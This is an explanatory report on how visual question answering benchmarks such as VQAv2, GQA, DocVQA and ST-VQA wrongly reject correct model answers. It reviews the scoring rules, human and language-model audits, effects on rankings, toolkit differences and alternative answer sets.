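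A short reference answer can also turn up inside an unrelated word. "I do not know" contains "no", and "covered" contains "red". Mathew and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked how many DocVQA answers occur in the text of their documents. The most common answer in the dataset, "2", also matches "2020" and "2pac". They found 87.00% of the test answers when they searched for any run of characters, but 77.00% when they matched whole units of text. Some of the extra matches may have been genuine, such as an answer with punctuation attached. Matching whole words prevents most false matches of this kind, but doesn't help with lists or with replies that mention an answer only to reject it.

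The last problem has grown as models have started to write out their reasoning. A model might mention Air France in its reasoning, answer Lufthansa, and still get credit for "Air France". *MemLens* (2026), a test of long-term memory in vision-language models, warns that containment inflates scores when the output includes reasoning, so it uses a judge as its main measure.

Containment also handles levels of detail awkwardly. The reply "dog" fails when the reference is "Newfoundland dog", though it must be true, but the reply "Newfoundland dog" passes when the reference is "dog", even if the animal is a poodle.

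### Which differences each rule tolerates

The table shows how the rules score a correct reply that still differs from the main reference answer in one respect after clean-up. "If stored" means that the reply earns full or partial credit if at least one of the ten workers wrote it in the same form. Similarity measures and language-model judges try to compare meanings, but none of these rules does.

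| Rule | Spelling | Extra words | Synonyms | Granularity | Different content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, one reference | no | no | no | no | no |
| VQA accuracy, ten references | if stored | if stored | if stored | if stored | if stored |
| ANLS, one reference | small differences, for partial credit | only if short, for partial credit | only if the spelling is similar | only if the spelling is similar | no |
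| 5% margin, one reference | no | no | no | only rounding of numbers | no |
| Containment, one reference | no | yes | no | only if the reply adds detail to the reference | only if the reply also contains the reference |

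## How often do correct answers fail to match, and for what reasons?

Researchers measure false rejections by comparing a benchmark's stored answers or automatic scores with human judgement. Three studies did this for questions about everyday photographs. Luo and colleagues reviewed questions and reference answers from GQA. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues had crowd workers judge a model's replies in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022), and Mañas and colleagues later did the same with other models. Their results apply to the datasets and models in use from 2021 to 2023. In 2026, Ye and colleagues audited more recent models on images that contain text, documents and charts.

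| | Luo and colleagues | Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues | Mañas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 600 questions with their reference answers | replies to as many as 10,000 questions per dataset | 22,050 replies |
| Datasets | GQA | VQAv2, GQA, Visual Genome, VizWiz | VQAv2, Visual Genome, OK-VQA |
| Judges | the researchers | five crowd workers per reply | five crowd workers per reply |
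| Did the judges see the reference answers? | yes | no | no |
| Votes for full credit | no vote | at least four of five | at least four of five |
| Agreement between judges | not reported | 32% of questions split three to two | Krippendorff's alpha of 62.0 |

The crowd workers in the second and third studies saw the picture, the question and the model's reply. They were supposed to accept a reply only if it matched the picture and answered the question directly and grammatically. For example, their instructions were to reject "at zoo" as an answer to "Is this at a museum?", even though the picture showed a zoo. They were not supposed to reject a reply for being short.

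A worker who saw the reference answer "balance" might reject "pushing" just because the two differ. Hiding the reference answers lets the worker judge the reply on its merits by looking only at the skiers, but the worker may then miss a detail that the original ten workers noticed.

### Problems with the questions in GQA

Luo and colleagues sorted the problems in their 600 questions into six types.

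| Problem | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym or broader term | 9.1% | the reference is "batter", but "batsman" is also correct |
| Several correct answers | 7.0% | "Which place is it?" has the reference "road", but some people would say "street" |
| Wrong reference answer | 6.7% | the reference says that a white door and a green logo have the same colour |
| Ambiguous object | 5.8% | the question is about the person in front of the cabinets, but there are two |
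| Missing object | 4.3% | "Does the marker look narrow?", but no marker is visible |
| Singular or plural | 1.0% | the reference is "women", but the picture shows one woman |

The shares add up to 33.9%, so at most about a third of the questions had a problem. With a sample of 600, the 9.1% for synonyms has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, so the true order of the most common problems could be different.

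The first two types don't correspond exactly to equivalent and alternative answers. "Road" and "street" are an example of "several correct answers", even though they mean nearly the same thing. Ambiguous objects are a clearer source of alternative answers, because a model can correctly describe the other person in front of the cabinets.

A wrong reference answer, like the one about the door and the logo, causes correct answers to be rejected and incorrect ones to be accepted. Recognising synonyms would not help. Luo and colleagues trace such cases to mistakes in the scene graphs.

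They also searched the scene graphs for questions that could refer to more than one object. These made up 2.92% of questions in the training data and 2.94% in the validation data, about half the 5.8% they found by hand in a different portion of GQA. The graphs may leave out objects visible in the image, such as the second person in front of the cabinets, which would explain part of the difference.

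These figures show how many questions could cause a scoring error, not how many replies the rule misjudged. When the reference answer is "batter", a model that says "batter" is marked correct even though "batsman" would also be valid, and a model trained on GQA has probably learned to say "batter". To reduce such errors, Luo and colleagues propose alternative answer sets, which add words of similar meaning to each reference answer.

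### How human and automatic scores differ

Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues trained models on one dataset and tested them on others to see whether the models learned to answer questions about images in general or only the questions in their training dataset. The models did much worse on unfamiliar datasets, and the researchers used human judgement to check how much of the drop came from the scoring.

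For this check, the researchers used two versions of ViLBERT, a vision-language model from 2019. One version chose its answer from a fixed list, and the other wrote its answer. They trained each version separately on VQAv2, GQA and Visual Genome. Crowd workers then judged the answers to 10,000 random questions from each of these datasets and to 1,440 questions from VizWiz. The VizWiz sample excluded questions marked as unanswerable in the reference answers.

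Human scores were up to 33.5 percentage points higher than automatic scores. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues' slides for a 2023 conference show that the largest difference was for the version of the model that wrote its answers. The difference was larger for that version than for the other on every dataset, probably because its wording varied more. For example, it might answer "pizza slices" where the reference was "pizza".

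The version with the fixed list usually got the higher automatic score, but the version that wrote its answers got the higher human score on all four datasets. One weakness of this comparison is that the workers judged a fixed-list version built with ViLBERT's official code, while the other version came from the researchers' own reimplementation. The researchers had no time to repeat the ratings, but they did not expect the difference in code to matter significantly.

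On most datasets, human judgement also raised models' scores more when they had been trained on a different dataset from the one they were tested on, probably because they had not learned what the reference answers were usually like. A model trained on VQAv2 answered "table" to a Visual Genome question and got no credit because the reference answer was "on table". When asked when a photo was taken, a model trained on VQAv2 gave the alternative answer "winter", while a model trained on Visual Genome gave the reference answer, "daytime".

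However, scoring explained only part of the drop on unfamiliar datasets. According to the slides, the version that wrote its answers still scored between 2.2 and 20.6 points lower after human evaluation. These models were also worse at answering questions from datasets they had not trained on.

### How many correct replies score below half

Mañas and colleagues counted how many individual replies the rule misjudged, which a difference between two average scores doesn't show. They took 2,450 questions for each of nine combinations of model and dataset. The models were BLIP-2, PromptCap, and two versions of BLIP, an older model, one trained on VQAv2 and the other on Visual Genome. PromptCap describes the picture in words and passes the description to the language model GPT-3. A reply got a human score of 1 if at least four of the five workers accepted it, 0.5 if two or three did, and 0 otherwise.

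For 3,601 replies (16.33% of the total), the human score was 1 but VQA accuracy was below 0.5, meaning that at most one of the ten reference answers matched the reply. The opposite case, a human score of 0 and VQA accuracy above 0.5, occurred 379 times (1.72%). In these strong disagreements, VQA accuracy underrated the reply more than nine times as often as it overrated it.

The 16.33% is a share of all replies, including wrong ones, so the rate among correct replies must be higher. Mañas and colleagues report average human scores of about 0.76 for BLIP-2 and PromptCap and 0.53 for BLIP. If these averages hold for all nine combinations, the rule gave less than half credit to at least a quarter of the replies with a human score of 1.

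The automatic scores were much more reliable for yes/no questions. The rank correlation between VQA accuracy and the human scores was 91.37 for yes/no questions and 56.64 for the others. A correlation of 100 would mean that both ranked the replies in the same order. The number of reference answers may also matter. For BLIP-2's replies, the correlation was 71.54 on VQAv2, which has ten reference answers per question, and 41.19 on Visual Genome, which has one, although these datasets also differ in other ways.

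Some researchers avoid open-ended questions because such questions can often have several correct answers. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) relabelled part of VQA v2.0 by hand to get a single dependable answer for each question, and kept only yes/no questions. But Mañas and colleagues found that even among their yes/no questions, 38.42% had both "yes" and "no" among the reference answers.

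### Reasons for the low scores

Mañas and colleagues then sorted 400 of the underrated replies by hand. They took 100 from BLIP-2 on each of the three datasets and 100 from PromptCap on VQAv2. They chose these two models because those models gave the most free-form replies.

| Category | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple answers | 34.25% | ski poles are for "balance" or "pushing" |
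| More or less detail, or more or fewer words | 27.75% | "on the right" and "right"; "pink" and "pink and orange and red" |
| Synonym | 21.0% | "no entry" and "do not enter" |
| Broad or bad question, or generic reply | 18.0% | "How many sheep are there?" "Many" |
| Error by the human raters | 8.25% | none given |
| Same word stem or different formatting | 5.75% | "rectangular" and "rectangle" |
| Broader or narrower term | 5.0% | "playing wii" and "playing video games" |
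| Reply of "unknown" | 3.75% | none given |
| Ambiguous object | 2.0% | "billboard" and "street sign", in a picture with several signs |

The shares add up to 125.75% because a reply could belong to more than one category.

The largest category is alternative answers. Mañas and colleagues note that some types of question tend to produce them. An answer to "Where is the clock?" can give the clock's position in the picture or relate it to nearby objects. Questions about what people are doing or feeling also allow several interpretations. Ambiguous objects were rarely recorded as the reason, but the researchers suspect that many were counted under "multiple answers".

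Synonyms and answers that share a word stem are the clearest equivalent answers, and together they make up at most 26.75% of the replies, less than "multiple answers" alone. The second-largest category includes some equivalent answers, such as "on the right" and "right", but also pairs like "pink" and "pink and orange and red", where one answer leaves out two of the colours. Mañas and colleagues don't report how this category divides, so it is unclear whether equivalent or alternative answers caused more of the low scores.

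In GQA, by contrast, synonyms and broader terms were the most common problem. This is probably because the program that generates GQA's questions leaves out many that have several possible answers, while people who write their own questions ask what things are for and why someone is posing.

Not all of the 400 replies were clearly correct. Human raters sometimes accept incomplete or vague answers. Mañas and colleagues give the example of a plane that the original workers described as red, white and blue. The model's answer, "white and red", got a human score of 1 and a VQA accuracy of 0. Under a strict reading of the question, it was right to withhold full credit, but giving none seems harsh.

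The 16.33% figure therefore somewhat overestimates false rejections. If 8.25% of the 3,601 replies were rater errors, the corrected figure would be about 15%. If all the "unknown" replies and those in the "broad or bad question" category also deserved no credit, it would be about 11%. These are rough estimates, because the 400 replies came in equal numbers from only four of the nine combinations and may not represent the rest.

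### When people gave lower scores than the rule

In Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues' study, human scores were lower than automatic scores for models trained on VQAv2 or GQA and tested on VQAv2, and for models trained and tested on GQA. The researchers had not expected this. When they examined replies that scored well automatically but that at least four workers had rejected, they found errors and inconsistencies in the reference answers.

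One such question was "Is the kite flying high enough?" Four of the original ten workers had answered "yes" and six "no". Four matches are enough for full credit, so both answers score 1. The model's output was "yes", which four of the five new workers rejected. In another case, six of the original ten workers had counted six animals in a picture, but four of the five new workers rejected the answer "6".

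Such cases were uncommon. In each test of 10,000 questions, between 48 and 128 replies had an automatic score of at least 90% but at least four votes against them. They could lower a model's score by at most about 1.3 points.

The voting rule probably lowered the human scores as well. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues counted a reply as correct only if at least four of the five workers accepted it. The workers split three to two, in one direction or the other, on 32% of the questions. If half of those splits favoured the model, a simple majority rule would have raised the human score by 16 points. The researchers chose the stricter rule to reduce noise, but it probably made the reported gains, including the 33.5 points, smaller than they would have been under a simple majority.

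Their quality control may have had a similar effect. They treated frequent disagreement with the automatic score as one of several signs that a worker was careless. They checked samples of the suspicious work before removing it, but they could still have excluded some careful workers who accepted correct replies that the rule had rejected.

### How far the human judgements can be trusted

Mañas and colleagues measured agreement among their raters with Krippendorff's alpha, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce. After the removal of low-quality work, the raters reached 62.0. The researchers call this relatively low and blame noise in the dataset and ambiguity in both the questions and the replies.

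To support this, they looked at ten replies that two or three of the five workers had accepted. One question asked how many ceiling lights there were. Two were directly visible and a third appeared only as a reflection, and three workers accepted "2". Another asked for the time of day, which was impossible to tell from the picture, and two workers accepted "noon". Some workers were too lenient, such as the two who accepted "kitten" as the breed of a cat. The pay, which was 15 cents for ten questions for most of the work, may not have encouraged much care.

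More raters would reduce careless errors but not settle whether a reflected light counts. For such questions, a human score of 0.5 may be more accurate than 0 or 1, but Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues' scale had no such middle value.

The second and third studies are also not fully independent. Aishwarya Agrawal worked on both, and Mañas and colleagues used the same rating form. If the form leads raters to judge leniently or strictly, it probably does so in both studies.

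All three studies found that the standard rules reject many correct answers, but their figures can't be meaningfully averaged because each measures something different. Luo and colleagues report a share of questions, regardless of the model's reply. Mañas and colleagues report a share of replies, counting only those where human judgments differed strongly from the rule's score. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues report a difference between average scores, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a rule rejected 20 correct replies out of 100 and accepted 10 wrong ones, it would have scored 30 replies incorrectly, but the human score would be only 10 points higher.

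## How much credit do recent models lose, and does it change comparisons?

Ye and colleagues' audit used a language model to recheck about 37,000 replies that six benchmarks had marked wrong. The replies came from four open models, which anyone can download (InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2), and two closed ones (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6).

The judge used only text, not the image. To test it, people labelled 570 of the rejected replies. They agreed with 97.6% of the judge's acceptances (precision), and the judge accepted 95.5% of the replies they considered acceptable (recall). A second text-only judge produced the same pattern across the benchmarks.

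The corrections below are the points a model gains when the accepted replies count as correct. The last column gives the lowest and highest share among the four open models.

| Benchmark | Mean correction, open models | Mean correction, closed models | Rejected replies that the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA | 9.2 | 8.7 | 28.5–47.7% |
| TextVQA | 4.9 | 5.0 | 21.2–32.2% |
| DocVQA | 2.4 | 3.5 | 18.9–46.1% |
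| InfographicVQA | 2.5 | 3.2 | 7.2–9.2% |
| ChartQA, questions by people | 2.8 | 1.8 | 6.6–14.1% |
| ChartQA, questions by a program | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0–4.1% |

A correction depends on how many replies the benchmark rejects and how many of those are acceptable:

correction = (100 − official score) × share of rejected replies accepted.

InternVL3 scored 84.3 on ST-VQA, so the benchmark rejected 15.7% of its replies. The judge accepted 47.7% of those, a correction of 7.5 points. DocVQA and InfographicVQA have nearly the same average correction, but for different reasons. The open models make far more real mistakes on InfographicVQA, so acceptable replies are a small share of the many that the benchmark rejects.

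Across all six benchmarks, the judge accepted a little under a third of the open models' 37,000 rejected replies. About 70% of those rejected replies came from ST-VQA, which has by far the most questions, so any pooled figure mostly reflects that benchmark.

### Numbers, text, codes and lists

Ye and colleagues sorted the questions into four groups by the type of answer they call for. They put the rest, which include almost half of the ST-VQA questions, in a fifth group.

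| Answer type | Reference answer | Rejected reply | Share of rejected replies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number or other single value | 2014 | a sentence saying that support peaks in 2014 with 52% | 21.1% |
| Text read from the image | SEPTRA | SEPTRA Suspension | 36.4% |
| Code or other identifier | C-5 | The women's gym is located in C-5 | 21.4% |
| List | Austria, Chile | Austria and Chile | 39.2% |

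There are few ways to write a number, so most rejected numeric answers are wrong. A list can vary in several ways, such as the order of the items and whether they are joined with "and" or a comma. Text in an image has no natural boundary, so the model may include more or less of it than the reference does. A medicine label, for example, might show a name, a form and a strength.

This helps explain why the machine-written ChartQA questions need almost no correction, since 86% of their answers are single values. But 76% of the human-written questions also have single-value answers, and the open models' average correction on that set is 2.8 points. Ye and colleagues found that answer type accounts for only 2.4% of the variation in whether a rejected reply was acceptable, compared with 5.0% for the benchmark a question came from. Annotation habits and scoring rules evidently matter too.

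### How far to trust the corrections

ST-VQA's own metric, ANLS, gives partial credit, but Ye and colleagues seem to have scored each reply as simply right or wrong. GPT-5.4's score of 76.4% on a sample of 500 questions is exactly 382 correct replies, and the judge accepted 47 of the other 118, which matches the reported 39.8%. Partial credit would rarely produce whole numbers like these. The paper also labels its example replies as right or wrong by exact match.

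Under ANLS, the loss on ST-VQA would probably be smaller, but it wouldn't disappear. The answer "SEPTRA Suspension" would still score 0 against the reference "SEPTRA", because 11 of its 17 characters are extra. Both rules are in use, and *m4c_evaluator.py*, an evaluation script in a public model repository, includes a version of each for ST-VQA.

The percentages for the closed models are based on very few replies. Ye and colleagues tested these models on 500 questions each from ST-VQA and TextVQA and 200 from each of the other benchmarks. The two closed models together supplied fewer than 700 of the 37,000 replies. On DocVQA, the judge accepted seven of GPT-5.4's nine rejected replies (77.8%). The resulting 3.5-point correction has a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 6.0. False rejections may plausibly make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models approach a perfect score, but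 nine replies are weak evidence for this.

A more basic limitation is that the judge can't see the image. It can match "Austria and Chile" to "Austria, Chile", but it can't confirm most alternative answers, such as the text of a second shop sign that the reference leaves out. The corrections therefore count mainly answers that are equivalent to the reference. The judge can also accept a wrong answer when a reply adds detail. If the label in the image had said "SEPTRA Tablets", the judge could not have detected that "SEPTRA Suspension" was wrong.

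The high recall doesn't rule out missed alternative answers. It is measured against human labels, so it would reveal them only if the labelers looked for them in the image. The second judge's agreement doesn't rule them out either, because that judge could miss the same answers.

Some corrected scores remain oddly low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets 69.4 on ST-VQA after correction, compared with 78.7 for the older Llama 3.2. Possible reasons include alternative answers that the judge could not confirm and empty or unusable replies, which Ye and colleagues recommend reporting separately.

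*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, deliberately uses a text-only judge. A judge that reads the document may miss text in a scanned page and then mark that text as fabricated when a model cites it. The text-only judge has to treat the reference answer as correct, so the references need to be reliable. Zhang changed 106 of the 1,082 annotations. In 26 cases the stored answer was wrong, in 16 it was incomplete, and in 19 the question had two defensible readings but the answer fitted only one.

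Zhang found these errors by reviewing questions that one system had answered confidently but received no credit for, so they don't show how common errors are across the whole benchmark. They do suggest that bad reference answers hurt strong systems most, because a weak system that would get the question wrong anyway loses no credit.

Ye and colleagues' audit also could only raise scores, because the judge reviewed only replies that the benchmarks had rejected. Wrong replies that the benchmarks had accepted still counted as correct.

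### What a simple program can recover

Some of the lost credit can be recovered without a language model. Ye and colleagues wrote rules that tidy up the reply, the reference answer or both before comparing them. Rules for the reply can, for example, shorten "Wednesday, May 3, 2006 at 9:00 a.m." to "May 3, 2006". Rules for the reference accept more ways of writing the stored answer.

| Repair | Net gain in correct replies | Correct replies lost | Change in overall score |
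|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 432 | 31 | +0.26 |
| Reference only | 1,767 | 0 | +1.06 |
| Both | 2,237 | 4 | +1.34 |

Repairing the references recovered four times as much credit as repairing the replies, so models seem to lose more credit because the stored answers are too narrow than because of extra words around their own answers. Lists gained the most, at 3.6 points with both repairs. Processing all 166,731 replies took about 45 seconds on one large machine.

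Together, the two repairs recovered only 17.4% of the replies that the judge considered wrongly rejected. On ST-VQA they added 1.7 points, compared with a correction of about 9 points. Most of the remaining replies involved paraphrases or other names for the same thing, which simple rules can't recognise.

The "correct replies lost" are those that passed before the repair and failed afterwards. The count doesn't include wrong replies that newly passed. Based on the reported percentages, the judge had not accepted roughly 200 of the recovered replies. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, but others could be wrong replies that newly passed.

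### Do the rankings change?

The corrections hardly change the order of the four open models. Only two of the 36 comparisons (six pairs of models on each of six benchmarks) reverse, both between Llama 3.2 and InternVL3. On TextVQA, Llama 3.2 leads by 84.0 to 82.7 before correction and trails by 87.4 to 87.5 afterwards. On DocVQA, InternVL3's lead of 1.4 points becomes a deficit of 0.2. In 2022, human judgement had changed the order of the two versions of ViLBERT much more.

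A large correction does little to a ranking if every model gets a similar one. On ST-VQA, the corrections are large for all four models, between 7.5 and 10.8 points, and their order stays the same. On DocVQA, the corrections are smaller, between 1.4 and 2.9 points, but some of the models are less than a point apart, so uneven corrections could change their order.

The gaps between models are less dependable than their order. Qwen2.5-VL's lead over Llama 3.2 on TextVQA grows from 0.3 to 2.0 points, and its lead over InternVL3 on DocVQA grows from 0.5 to 2.1. InternVL3's lead over Gemma 3 on ST-VQA shrinks from 12.7 to 9.4.

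The lost credit distorts comparisons between benchmarks more. Qwen2.5-VL's lowest official score of the three is 75.8 on ST-VQA, below 78.4 on ChartQA's human-written questions and 80.1 on InfographicVQA. After correction, ST-VQA is its highest at 85.6, compared with 81.4 on ChartQA and 82.0 on InfographicVQA. A developer who relied on the official scores might try to improve how the model reads signs in photographs, even though it does worse on charts and infographics.

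The top models on the DocVQA leaderboard are now so close that small corrections could matter. *Where is this coming from?* (2025) reports that the best model was within 2 points of human performance in January 2025. *NEXT* (2026) lists three single models with ANLS scores of 97.28, 97.25 and 96.91, compared with 98.11 for people. ANLS gives partial credit for near misses, so Ye and colleagues' corrections don't apply directly, but the 0.03-point gap between the top two models could easily come from wording. So could the gains from some of the steps used to train the leading model, which added between 0.15 and 0.48 points each.

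Other recent audits also find that rankings mostly survive, with some exceptions:

- *OMIBench* (2026), a test of olympiad-level reasoning over several images, found that rule-based accuracy underrates strong models and overrates weak ones. The strong models reasoned correctly but worded their answers differently from the reference, while weak models sometimes reached the right option by faulty reasoning. The ranking stayed largely the same.
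- *MemLens* rescored the replies of 34 systems with fixed rules and compared the results with a judge's. The rank correlation was 0.78, and the two top tens had seven systems in common. The paper concludes that the top of the leaderboard keeps its order, which is generous when three of the ten places change hands. It attributes the difference mainly to a lenient judge, which raised accuracy by about 5 points.
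- *Synthetic Document Question Answering in Hungarian* (2025) compared versions of a model during training. ANLS always rose, but accuracy according to a judge sometimes fell, so a developer who picked a version by ANLS could have picked a worse one.
- In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, the order can reverse. Gemma 3 12B came out ahead of Qwen3.5-27B by ANLS, although the judge gave it less than half as many points.

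Zhang argues that string comparison distorts rankings because it penalises lists and free text most, but gives no before-and-after ranking to show how much.

Scores can also change with the version of the model used as a judge. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) used two versions of GPT-4o to grade the same replies from 12 models. One version gave scores about 6% higher, but both ranked the models in the same order.

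### How small changes to the prompt flip results

All of these comparisons use a fixed prompt. Ye and colleagues also tried seven harmless variants of each question, five with a reworded prompt and two with a change in the surrounding context, and counted how often a reply went from right to wrong or the reverse under the official rule. This happened on 29.4% of InfographicVQA questions for Gemma 3 and on 1.8% of the machine-written ChartQA questions for InternVL3.

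Those are the extremes for two individual models. The paper's averages over three open models run from 2.8% to 22.7%, a narrower range because averaging evens out the differences between models. The averages exclude Qwen2.5-VL, whose results varied much more. It scored 86.8% on TextVQA under one variant but 25.8% under the variant that lowered its score most, where it replied at length.

Average scores show only part of this instability. InternVL3's TextVQA score moved by only 0.6 points, although 3.7% of its outcomes flipped between right and wrong. Gemma 3's 14.8-point loss on InfographicVQA, combined with its flip rate, implies that about 22% of the questions went from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right.

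Not every flip is a scoring error, since a different prompt can also change a model's answer. Rewording the prompt lowered official scores by 6.7 points on average and corrected accuracy by 2.8 points, which suggests that more than half of the drop came from how models worded their answers. Changing the context lowered official scores by 4.7 points and left corrected accuracy about the same. The exact split is uncertain because the paper's breakdown by answer type shows much larger falls in true accuracy, between 9.5 and 11.9 points.

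### What evaluation toolkits do today

Researchers usually use a toolkit that supplies the prompt, runs the model and scores the replies, rather than writing their own scoring program. These toolkits usually apply the traditional rules. VLMEvalKit scores GQA by exact match and TextVQA by VQA accuracy. EvalScope keeps the rules that Mathew and colleagues chose for DocVQA and that Masry and colleagues chose for ChartQA. Its prompts for both benchmarks include an instruction to end with a line that starts with "ANSWER:", which leaves the model room to explain its answer first.

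Details of these programs can decide whether a reply passes. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* describes how VLMEvalKit converts percentages to decimals for ChartQA, so that "52%" becomes 0.52. By this description, the reply "52%" fails if the reference answer is "52", because the program compares 0.52 with 52.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation*, measured how much the toolkit and prompt affect scores. They scored two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni with VLMEvalKit and another toolkit, lmms-eval. They used each benchmark's usual prompt, which asks for a particular format, such as a single word or phrase, and also tried one general prompt that didn't specify a format.

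On GQA, the larger version scored 70.1 in VLMEvalKit with the usual prompt and 0.9 with the general one, while the smaller version fell from 70.4 to 29.3. The general-prompt scores alone would suggest that the larger model could barely interpret images. But a small text-only judge that Lee and colleagues trained gave both models scores between 63 and 67 under both prompts. The judge is also imperfect, because with the usual prompt it gave lower scores than exact match, even though it should accept any reply identical to the reference.

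The toolkits can give different scores even with the same prompt. On OCRBench, the smaller model scored 82.2 in lmms-eval and 25.6 in VLMEvalKit. Lee and colleagues add that two toolkits may both report ANLS but use different thresholds.

Their own system shows how strange leading models' results can look. In this table, MMBench is a multiple-choice test, and the other two columns are ANLS scores.

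| Model | MMBench | DocVQA | InfographicVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8 | 88.9 | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 61.4 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 84.1 | 87.3 | 57.7 |

Claude Opus 4.8 probably scored half as much as a model with 3 billion parameters because it gives longer answers, which lowers ANLS scores, rather than because it reads documents less well. Ye and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.5 on their sample of 200 DocVQA questions, about 27 points more than here. The two studies used different questions and scoring rules, but ANLS is the more lenient rule, so it should have produced the higher score.

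Format can also distort comparisons between methods. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* combines a model's predictions for several altered versions of the same input. Without this method, the model scored 73.2 on TextVQA but 0.0 on GQA and OCRVQA, a benchmark of questions about book covers. The method raised the average over nine benchmarks from 43.8 to 47.9, and about half of that gain came from GQA and OCRVQA. The improvement on those two may reflect better answers or more answers in the expected form.

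Losses like these often affect a single model. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found this even in a multiple-choice test, where the scoring program only has to pick out a letter. The program and a judge scored 229 replies differently, all from GPT-5 nano, which answered 10% of the questions in prose. They agreed on every reply from the two open models in the comparison.

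Some researchers now add a judge to the traditional rules. *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* reports a score assigned by a language model alongside each benchmark's official score. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of finding small details in crowded scenes, tries exact match first and uses a judge only for replies that don't match. This judge is also given the image, unlike the one in Ye and colleagues' audit.

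## Does storing more reference answers solve the problem?

Storing more answers for a question makes a correct reply more likely to match one of them. The extra answers can come from people or from a program that expands the existing ones. A program is inexpensive but mainly finds new wordings. When Ye and colleagues expanded the stored answers this way, most of the correct replies that had been rejected still didn't match. People also supply answers with different content, but only those they think of.

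### What ten people miss

If 10% of people would say ski poles are for "skating", each worker who writes a reference answer has a 90% chance of writing something else. With ten workers, the chance that none writes "skating" is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In that case, a model that answers "skating" scores zero.

Otherwise, the credit depends on the number of workers, n, who wrote "skating". The probability of each n is

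P(n) = C(10, n) × 0.1ⁿ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ⁿ,

where C(10, n) is the number of ways to choose n workers from ten. Multiplying each probability by the official score for that many matches, then adding the results, gives the expected VQA accuracy.

| Workers who wrote "skating" | Probability | Official score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.349 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.3 | 0.116 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.6 | 0.116 |
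| 3 | 0.057 | 0.9 | 0.052 |
| 4 or more | 0.013 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.297 |

"Skating" therefore earns about 0.30 on average. With a single reference, it has a 10% chance of matching, so it earns 0.10.

If half of all people would say "balance", the same calculation gives that answer an expected score of 0.96 with ten references and 0.50 with one. The next table shows other cases.

| Share of people who give the answer | Chance that all ten miss it | Expected score, ten references | Expected score, one reference |
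|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 3% | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 60% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Storing ten reference answers nearly solves the problem for common answers. It also triples the expected credit for rare answers, but that credit remains low. If a question had ten equally popular valid answers, each would score 0.30 on average, so even a perfect model would lose 70% of the credit.

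Giving full credit for a single match would raise the average score for "skating" to 0.65 with ten references. Under that rule, a benchmark would need 29 workers to have a 95% chance of collecting an answer that 10% of people give, and 299 workers for an answer that 1% give.

The calculation assumes that the workers answer independently and that the percentages refer to identical strings after clean-up. If half of the 10% wrote "skating" and half "to skate", each version would earn only 0.15. One remedy is to group the wordings before counting. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) describes *ProtoQA*, a text-only dataset of common-sense questions, which sorts people's answers into clusters and stores the number of votes for each.

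Nothing in the calculation requires the answer to be true, either. A mistake that 10% of people make also earns 0.30.

### Alternative answer sets

GQA stores one answer per question, and a program wrote it, so there are no other workers' answers to draw on. Luo and colleagues, whose audit of GQA had found many problems with synonyms, built a list of acceptable substitutes for each answer in the dataset. Their procedure has four steps:

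1. Collect candidates from four sources. WordNet is a database of English words, their synonyms and their broader terms. ConceptNet is a network of everyday concepts. The other two sources, BERT and counter-fitting, represent words as lists of numbers, so that a program can look for words with similar numbers.
2. Take 50 sentences from GQA that contain the stored answer, and replace it with the candidate in each. A language model trained to judge entailment, meaning whether one sentence implies another, rates each pair from 0 to 1.
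3. Average the 50 ratings and discard the candidate if the average is below 0.5.
4. Keep the six candidates with the highest averages.

The second step is needed because similarity alone lets in words that a test of vision must distinguish. For example, BERT produced "man" as a substitute for "woman". The limit of six was a compromise, since scores rose markedly as the limit went from two to six but only slightly after that, and a limit of nine let in noise.

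A reply that matches a substitute earns that substitute's average rating, which is between 0.5 and 1. Luo and colleagues rescored two vision-language models from 2019, ViLBERT and LXMERT.

| Dataset | Model | Original score | Score with alternative answer sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | LXMERT | 60.06 | 64.55 |
| GQA | ViLBERT | 60.13 | 64.39 |
| VQA 2.0 | LXMERT | 69.98 | 70.80 |
| VQA 2.0 | ViLBERT | 77.65 | 78.28 |

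The gains on VQA 2.0 are small, as Luo and colleagues expected, because that dataset already stores ten answers per question. On GQA, LXMERT gains 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 from ConceptNet alone and 1.7 from WordNet alone. The two models also switch rank on GQA, though they were less than 0.2 points apart both times.

Sets of six reference answers, each a word or short phrase, suited the models of the time, which chose their answers from a list. A full sentence from a newer model won't match any of these references unless the scoring program first extracts its key words.

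To check the sets, Luo and colleagues asked three annotators whether each substitute could replace the original answer, and kept those that a majority approved. The original and approved sets overlapped by 80.5%. Since the annotators could remove answers but not add any, this means they rejected about a fifth of the stored answers. The figure does not show how many valid answers were missing.

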